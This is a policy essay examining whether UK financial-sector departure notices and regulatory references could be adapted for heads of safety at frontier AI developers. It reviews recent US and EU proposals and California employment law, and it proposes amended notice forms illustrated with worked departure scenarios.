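The Committee wanted clearer duties for people who use AI at financial firms, but it did not propose extending the SMCR to the companies that develop the models, and no published proposal to do so appears to exist. Lord Holmes's proposal would have created a named officer but not required regulatory approval, departure notices or references. The EU code allocates responsibility within a company but lets the company choose the people. Anyone applying the two SMCR duties to frontier AI developers would therefore have to design the scheme largely from scratch, starting with a legal definition of the posts it covered.

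## Whether the two duties would carry over to AI safety roles

A law could probably require AI developers to report the departure of a head of safety, much as UK banks report the departure of a chief risk officer. But Form C, if copied unchanged, would omit the information the regulator most needs. The duty to provide references would be harder to copy, because the industry has few employers and no common code of conduct, and a company may treat something as misconduct that the leaver regards as raising the alarm.

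The case for copying the departure notice rests on four premises:

1. A law can define the role.
2. A regulator exists that can receive the notice and act on it.
3. The duty can work without the regulator approving the person first.
4. The regulator would learn something it needs from the notice.

The case for copying references needs three more:

5. The industry has an agreed code of conduct to report against.
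6. Enough employers would have to request references and provide them.
7. Employers would not pass on a record of dissent as a record of misconduct.

Nobody appears to have published this whole argument. Published proposals support some of its steps, mainly those about the role and the regulator. The premises about references, and most of the objections and replies, are inferences from how the UK rules and US law work.

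### Premise 1: a law can define the role

Several proposals from 2026 would create such a role in the United States. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would make each large developer name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would have developers designate "safety officers", who would together form a committee with a direct line to the board of a new industry regulator. A framework from the US congresswoman Pramila Jayapal calls for an independent chief safety officer at each AI company, reporting to the company's board, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company".

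These proposals give the officer a title and a broad duty but do not define the job precisely. UK law defines a senior management function by what the holder does. A similar definition could cover anyone responsible for deciding whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release, or for advising the chief executive or board on that decision.

A developer might try to avoid the duty by dividing the job. OpenAI, for example, says it has separate leaders for different kinds of risk. If the law covered only one "head of safety", the company could lose one of these leaders without reporting it. If the law defined the role by the work involved, it would cover all of them. It could also require a named holder for every part of the job.

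It would be harder to stop a chief executive from taking the role himself, and then the only reportable departure would be his own. A law could forbid the same person from holding both jobs, much as the EU code's model arrangement separates the executive who monitors risk from those who run research or products, though a small developer might find this expensive.

### Premise 2: a regulator can receive the notice and act on it

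A regulator can demand notices only from the companies that the law covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large developers as companies, rather than be triggered by particular models or uses of AI. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier.

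Many earlier proposals instead covered models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this measure is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a Californian bill vetoed that month. Companies can also dispute what to count, such as failed training runs or the computation used to generate training data.

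Their other argument, which is more relevant to departures, is that some dangers come from how a company operates and not from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine that has left the factory, by contrast, seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next.

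A head of safety's resignation is a change in the company that can happen between model releases. If a developer had duties only when it released a new model, it would not have to tell anyone about such a resignation. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, without endorsing it, that a law might require developers to have a chief risk officer who reports to the board, but they do not discuss what should happen when that officer leaves.

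Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to entity-based rules. A developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to spot. The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based rules might then be insufficient, though they think the largest developers would still need them. A departure notice requirement would have the same gap, since a start-up below the threshold could lose its head of safety without having to tell the regulator.

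Recent American proposals combine the two approaches. ARI's proposal would cover a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and has spent $100 million on training in the past year. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework would cover developers of very large models that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. In the UK, by contrast, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* calls for safety requirements on the models themselves, including compulsory testing before release. Such a law would not necessarily require developers to report staff changes.

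#### Who would read the notice

The EU's AI Office is the closest existing body to a supervisor. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and large developers also send it a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). An emergency agency could keep a departure notice on file, but questioning a company's management about it is a different kind of work.

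The heads of three leading developers have each called for a different kind of new body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power from the start to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, which regulates US brokers under government supervision. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could become compulsory. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum led by the United States. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that in July 2026 the White House was reviewing another plan based on FINRA.

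None of these bodies existed by early December 2026. The White House accord that developers signed in September is voluntary, though AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says it left open the possibility of later regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and members of both parties support compulsory risk frameworks for frontier developers. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests the states may move faster.

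What a regulator can do matters as much as whether one exists. Under the draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress, the Department of Commerce would receive incident reports, but it could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A head of safety's resignation would rarely prove such a risk.

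ARI's blueprint would suit a departure notice better. Examiners would supervise each developer continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest US banks, and an incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure could prompt a special examination. ARI does not suggest departures as a trigger, but Congress could easily add them.

A new regulator might still lack the staff to follow up the notices it receives. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) raises this problem for pre-release testing, arguing that a testing requirement would have real force only if the federal testing centre could keep pace with every frontier release. Departure notices would need far less work. If ten developers each had four named safety roles, and each role changed hands every two years, the regulator would receive about 20 notices a year. It could then interview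 every leaver, which the UK regulators are not required to do.

### Opt-in certification as an alternative

If Congress creates no regulator, developers might accept oversight in return for a legal benefit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes such a scheme. A government commission licenses several private bodies, each with its own published technical standards for safety and security. A developer chooses one body, which audits the developer once a year and certifies it if it meets the standards. In exchange, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's models cannot sue the developer for damages unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

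A private body could make departure notices a condition of certification without first having to approve the head of safety. If a company failed to report a departure, the body could withdraw the company's certificate and the legal protection that comes with it. Ball does not propose this, but his scheme gives the private bodies wide freedom over their methods.

The private bodies would compete for clients, which would give them a reason to be lenient. In Ball's design, the commission can revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that the body certified then loses its protection from lawsuits. That gives developers a reason to avoid a lax body. But the penalty is drastic, and the commission would be unlikely to impose it over one company's late departure notice. A developer facing an awkward resignation could also leave the scheme if it valued silence more than the legal protection.

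Proposals also differ on whether developers who comply should get protection from liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) favours certification by a federal body, with a cap on liability as the incentive, as in the US nuclear industry. ARI would give developers no immunity for complying. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the threat of liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, would make developers take their other duties seriously.

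California's SB 53 already allows a simpler arrangement, in which a large developer could promise in its published safety framework to tell the state whenever its head of safety left. Kodama and Chen explain that the state can fine large developers up to $1 million for each failure to follow their frameworks. The promise would therefore be enforceable while it remained in the framework, but the developer could remove it later by publishing the change with a justification.

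### Premise 3: the duty can work without prior approval

A firm files Form C when someone leaves a role that the regulator approved them to hold. In the case of a bank's chief risk officer, the PRA has already assessed him, knows what he was responsible for, and can refuse him approval when he next applies. A regulator that had never approved an AI company's head of safety would have no record of approval to update and no later application to decide, so it might have little use for the notice.

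Existing rules show that a departure notice can be useful even when no regulator approved the person's appointment. UK firms must currently update the public Directory when a certified employee leaves, although regulators do not approve these employees. US listed companies must announce the departure of their top executives, whom the stock market regulator does not vet. The UK regulators also plan to replace approval with notification for some senior managers. The PRA had already said in *CP18/25* that it would consider which roles could do without approval, and that it expected the change to reduce the burden on firms significantly.

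The regulator would still need to know who held the post and what the job involved. ARI's blueprint would provide most of this information by requiring developers to name the responsible officer and file their frameworks with the regulator. A short statement of responsibilities, like the UK's, would provide the rest.

The test for an urgent notice would have to change. A UK departure form is "qualified", and therefore urgent, mainly when it contains information about the manager's fitness. That information matters little if the regulator makes no decision about fitness. For AI developers, a better test would be whether the departure leaves a gap in safety work. The company might have to send the notice within a day if it had no replacement, if the leaver had an unresolved objection, or if it was about to release a model.

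Thomas proposes a compromise between approval and simple notification, in which safety officers who sign off certain tests could need a licence from the industry regulator. The licence would make them personally accountable and give them a professional standing they could take between employers, as actuaries and lawyers do. It could make it easier for them to refuse to sign, but an employer could also threaten to report a troublesome officer to the licensing body.

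Full approval also carries a political risk. Thomas notes that the US president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. If such an agency had to approve every head of safety, it could reject candidates for their views or keep a post empty by delaying its decision. A duty to report appointments and departures gives the government much less control over whom a company hires.

### Premise 4: the regulator would learn something it needs

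The press already covers senior departures from AI developers closely, so a regulator might learn little from a form with "resignation" ticked as the reason for leaving. Someone who leaves and wants to warn others can write an essay, as David Robinson did after leaving OpenAI, or use the whistleblowing channels in California and the EU.

But press coverage is a poor substitute for a notice, as the conflicting accounts of OpenAI's Preparedness team showed. Even a basic notice would give the regulator the date, the post and the name of the person taking over, and the company would be responsible for its accuracy.

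The regulator needs the leaver's knowledge more than it needs this administrative information. Developers use their most advanced models internally before the public sees them, and ARI says they have an incentive to keep that work private. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. A head of safety may have seen test results that no outsider has, or know that the company overruled a warning, but a form copied from Form C would have no question about either.

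The premise therefore holds only weakly for a copied form. It would hold much more strongly if the form asked about safety objections, but a company might respond by telling its head of safety less or by choosing someone who seldom objects. Most people also change jobs for ordinary reasons, so supervisors should treat a notice as a reason to ask questions, not as evidence that a model is dangerous.

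### Premise 5: there is an agreed code of conduct

UK references rely on common standards. When a bank discloses that it disciplined a dealer for lack of integrity, the next employer knows which rule she broke, and its own staff are bound by the same rule. AI developers have no equivalent. SB 53 and the EU code place duties mainly on companies, and each company writes its own rules for staff.

A basic code would not be hard to draft, because most of the FCA's Conduct Rules would make sense in any industry. Safety researchers, like bankers, can act with integrity, take due care and be open with regulators. The industry regulator that Thomas proposes could publish such a code and discipline people who broke it.

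A duty of care would be harder to apply. Two competent people can disagree about whether the same test results show that a model is safe to release. Banks can judge a lending decision against their long experience of bad loans, but nobody has comparable experience of the worst harms that AI developers are trying to prevent. ARI's minimum standards would help over time, since its regulator would update them regularly using research and examination findings.

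If the law required references before there was a code of conduct, employers would have to report breaches of their own policies. Those policies are likely to define breaches of confidentiality more clearly than careless safety judgements. Someone who leaked information would therefore be more likely to get an adverse reference than someone who approved a release without reading the test results.

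### Premise 6: enough employers would take part

The SMCR covers so many firms that an employer may know nothing about a candidate's previous workplace. Frontier AI has perhaps five to ten employers, and the people who hire heads of safety probably know many of the candidates already, so a formal reference would add less than it does in finance.

A bad reference would also do more damage in frontier AI than in finance. Someone who gets one from a small financial adviser has thousands of other possible employers. In frontier AI, two or three could close much of the field to them. The former employer would also often be writing to a direct competitor that had just hired away a valuable employee, so it might be tempted to exaggerate a fault. The competitor might use its questions to try to learn the former employer's secrets.

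Having few employers makes it easier to bind them all, but many safety staff move to places the law would not cover, such as universities, charities, start-ups and government bodies. The UK rules have the same gap, since they do not cover employers outside finance.

Competition law is another obstacle. In 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies over agreements not to recruit each other's staff. A small group of rivals who regularly exchanged adverse information about employees would attract similar suspicion. Thomas wants a law that exempts safety cooperation from competition rules, and Ball suggests that a government or private body should pass safety information between companies. Either idea could be extended to references, though neither Thomas nor Ball proposes this.

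#### Hiring across borders

The leading developers have offices in several countries. Suppose a safety researcher in London applies to a company in San Francisco. Her UK employer has a duty of care to her when it writes a reference and must follow data protection law when it sends one abroad. An American law might require the San Francisco company to request the reference, but it could not easily force a UK employer with no US business to provide one.

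Under Thomas's proposal, foreign developers would have to follow the industry regulator's rules in the US market but could not join it or vote. A Chinese developer could have to meet American safety standards before selling a model in the US, and still ignore a question about a former employee in Beijing. The UK makes the hiring firm ask anyway, and accepts a missing answer if the firm can prove that a legal barrier prevented one. This would work reasonably well between London and California, but badly with countries that treat the information as a state secret.

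#### What US law allows an employer to say

American employers generally have no duty to give a reference. Many confirm only job titles and dates, because an unfavourable reference can lead to a lawsuit. California's rules matter most, since several leading AI developers have their headquarters there.

California's Civil Code gives employers a qualified privilege for references. It protects what a former employer says about someone's job performance or qualifications if a prospective employer asked for the information and the statement is based on credible evidence and made without malice. The former employer may also say whether it would rehire the person. The privilege does not cover statements about a candidate's legally protected speech or activities. A company could therefore lose the privilege by writing that its head of safety had reported a danger to the state attorney general.

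The state's Labor Code also makes it a crime for an employer to use misrepresentation to stop a former employee from getting a job. The former employee can sue for three times their losses. If asked, an employer may still say truthfully why it dismissed someone or why they left.

Employers can also be liable for references that are too favourable. In *Randi W. v Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school districts had recommended a former employee without mentioning allegations of sexual misconduct, and a pupil at his next school said that he had assaulted her. The California Supreme Court held that the writer of a misleading recommendation can be liable if it creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury to others. Someone who writes nothing does not normally face this liability, so employers are often safest saying very little.

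UK-style references would partly conflict with these rules. A UK firm must sometimes update a reference without being asked. California's specific protection for references covers only information given on request, so an employer that volunteered an update would have to rely on a more general privilege. A law that made references compulsory would need to protect employers who gave them carefully. It should keep the Labor Code's penalties for misrepresentation, because they would be the leaver's main defence against a dishonest former employer.

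### Premise 7: employers would not report dissent as misconduct

An employer can punish dissent by disciplining an employee for real misconduct that it would have overlooked in someone who agreed with it. Someone who argues against a release for weeks may also copy a document to the wrong colleague, miss a deadline or speak sharply to a manager. Outsiders can seldom tell from the stated reason alone whether the employer was punishing the misconduct or the dissent.

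Existing whistleblowing rules give some protection. Kodama and Chen note that the EU code lists "negative evaluations" among the forbidden forms of retaliation. A damaging reference written because someone reported a serious risk to the authorities could plausibly count as one. California's general whistleblowing law covers all employees who report a breach of the law to the authorities or to a manager.

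Many protest resignations would fall outside these rules. A head of safety might object to a lawful release and never contact the authorities, or she might go to a newspaper. Even if a law banned mentioning protected disclosures in a reference, employers could still report the misplaced document. The next employer would learn about a security breach by someone in a highly trusted post, but not about the dispute that explains why the company took it so seriously.

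The risk would be smaller if references covered only findings that an independent body, such as a court or a regulator, had made after giving the person a chance to respond. Such references would omit much real misconduct, and the findings would often come too late for the next employer to use. These drawbacks would still be acceptable in an industry where some of the most useful information comes from people who object to what their employer is doing. The UK regulators plan to drop most compulsory references even in financial services, where offences are much better defined.

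### One head of safety, three departures

Suppose an AI developer in San Francisco comes under a new law that copies Form C, the Conduct Rules and the regulatory reference. Its head of safety leaves on Monday 1 March 2027, so the company has until 15 March to notify the regulator. She might leave for any of three reasons.

| Reason for leaving | Copied Form C | Copied reference |
|---|---|---|
| A rival offers her a better job | Resignation, with no explanation | Her posts and dates, with no findings or discipline |
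| The company released a model against her advice | Resignation, with no explanation | Her posts and dates, with no findings or discipline |
| The company dismissed her for leaking test results to a reporter | An early warning, then a qualified form with the company's account | The dismissal and the rule that she broke |

The regulator would receive the same form whether she had left for more money or because she thought the company had released a dangerous model. It would get an urgent, detailed notice only about the leak. That notice would cover what she did with the test results, but the company would not have to include what the results showed.

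### Three amendments to the form

A few changes to the notice would tell the regulator more about the employer. They have these origins:

| Amendment | Closest existing rule or published proposal | What appears to be new |
|---|---|---|
| A statement by the leaver | Reasons given by departing auditors in the UK; directors' letters under US stock market rules | Extending this to a head of safety |
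| A question about unresolved safety objections | None | The whole question |
| A handover record | The FCA's handover duty; Kierans and colleagues on recording decisions about risk | Sending the record to an AI regulator |

#### A statement by the leaver

The regulator would send the leaver a copy of the company's notice and ask her to reply directly with her own account. In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 requires an auditor who stops acting for a listed company to send the company a statement of the reasons and copy it to the audit regulator. FINRA's rules also address part of the problem with Form C by requiring a US brokerage to file a notice, Form U5, within 30 days of a broker's departure and give the broker a copy.

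A compulsory statement would produce more information, but it could force someone to describe her own part in a breach. It would be fairer to require the regulator to ask and let her choose whether to answer. The law should void any settlement term that would stop her from replying, and protect her from being sued over an honest statement. She might still stay silent to avoid trouble or to keep a good relationship with her next employer. An interview could help, because some people will tell a supervisor at the regulator things they would not put in writing.

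#### A question about unresolved safety objections

The company and the leaver would each have to state whether she had an unresolved objection, made in writing and on safety grounds in the past year, to the company's training, using or releasing a model. Answering yes would not imply that the objection was correct. An objection would count as resolved if the company had acted on it or she had accepted its reply. The company would attach the objection and any response.

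Since the company would be responsible for its own answer, the regulator could learn of the dispute even if the leaver said nothing. The company could try to avoid a "yes" by discouraging written objections. A cautious head of safety might object to everything, to protect herself if something later went wrong. The attached documents would help the regulator tell a serious warning from a routine one. For such filings, the law could adopt a useful principle from ARI's blueprint, that no developer should be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, and penalize only false answers.

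#### A handover record

The leaver would write down which tests were unfinished, which known risks the company had accepted and why, and which objections remained open. Her successor and the regulator would both receive the record. Kierans and colleagues want developers to document how they weigh risks against other aims. They cite research which found that, before the Fukushima disaster, companies in Japan's nuclear industry had overlooked uncomfortable knowledge while following formal procedures.

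Someone who loses her job without warning cannot write a careful handover. The company would therefore have to keep the record up to date while she was in the job, which would also make it harder to misrepresent events after a quarrel. The record might contain details that could help an attacker, so the regulator would have to keep it secure and exempt it from freedom of information requests. ARI proposes similar protection for developers' reports on automated research.

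### The same departures with the amended form

If the head of safety leaves for the rival, the company answers "no" to the question about objections. She confirms this and adds nothing. Her handover record lists two unfinished tests of a model due for release in April. The regulator asks who will complete them, and the exchange might take an afternoon in total.

If she leaves because of the release, the company has to answer "yes" and attach her February memo. In it she wrote that the model could help people carry out cyberattacks and that the company's system for detecting misuse was not ready. The company also attaches its reply, in which it argued that the tests overstated the danger. The regulator can interview her, ask for the test results and check whether the detection system now works, while there is still time to limit access to the model. It might decide that the company's judgement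 was reasonable.

The leak is harder to judge. The company reports that she broke its confidentiality policy, and she replies that it had given the regulator a misleading summary of the test results. The regulator cannot tell from these two statements who is right, but it can now compare the summary with the results. Even if her complaint is true, the leak might still have been wrong, for example if the documents explained how to carry out an attack. US trade secrets law would have protected her if she had given the documents to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected breach of the law, but it does not protect her for sending them to a reporter.

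The amendments would do less to improve her reference. A new employer should see her response to the dismissal, although the UK template does not require the reference to include it. But her answers about safety objections should go only to the regulator. If the reference included them, every future employer would know that she had opposed a release, including employers who want a head of safety who won't oppose releases.
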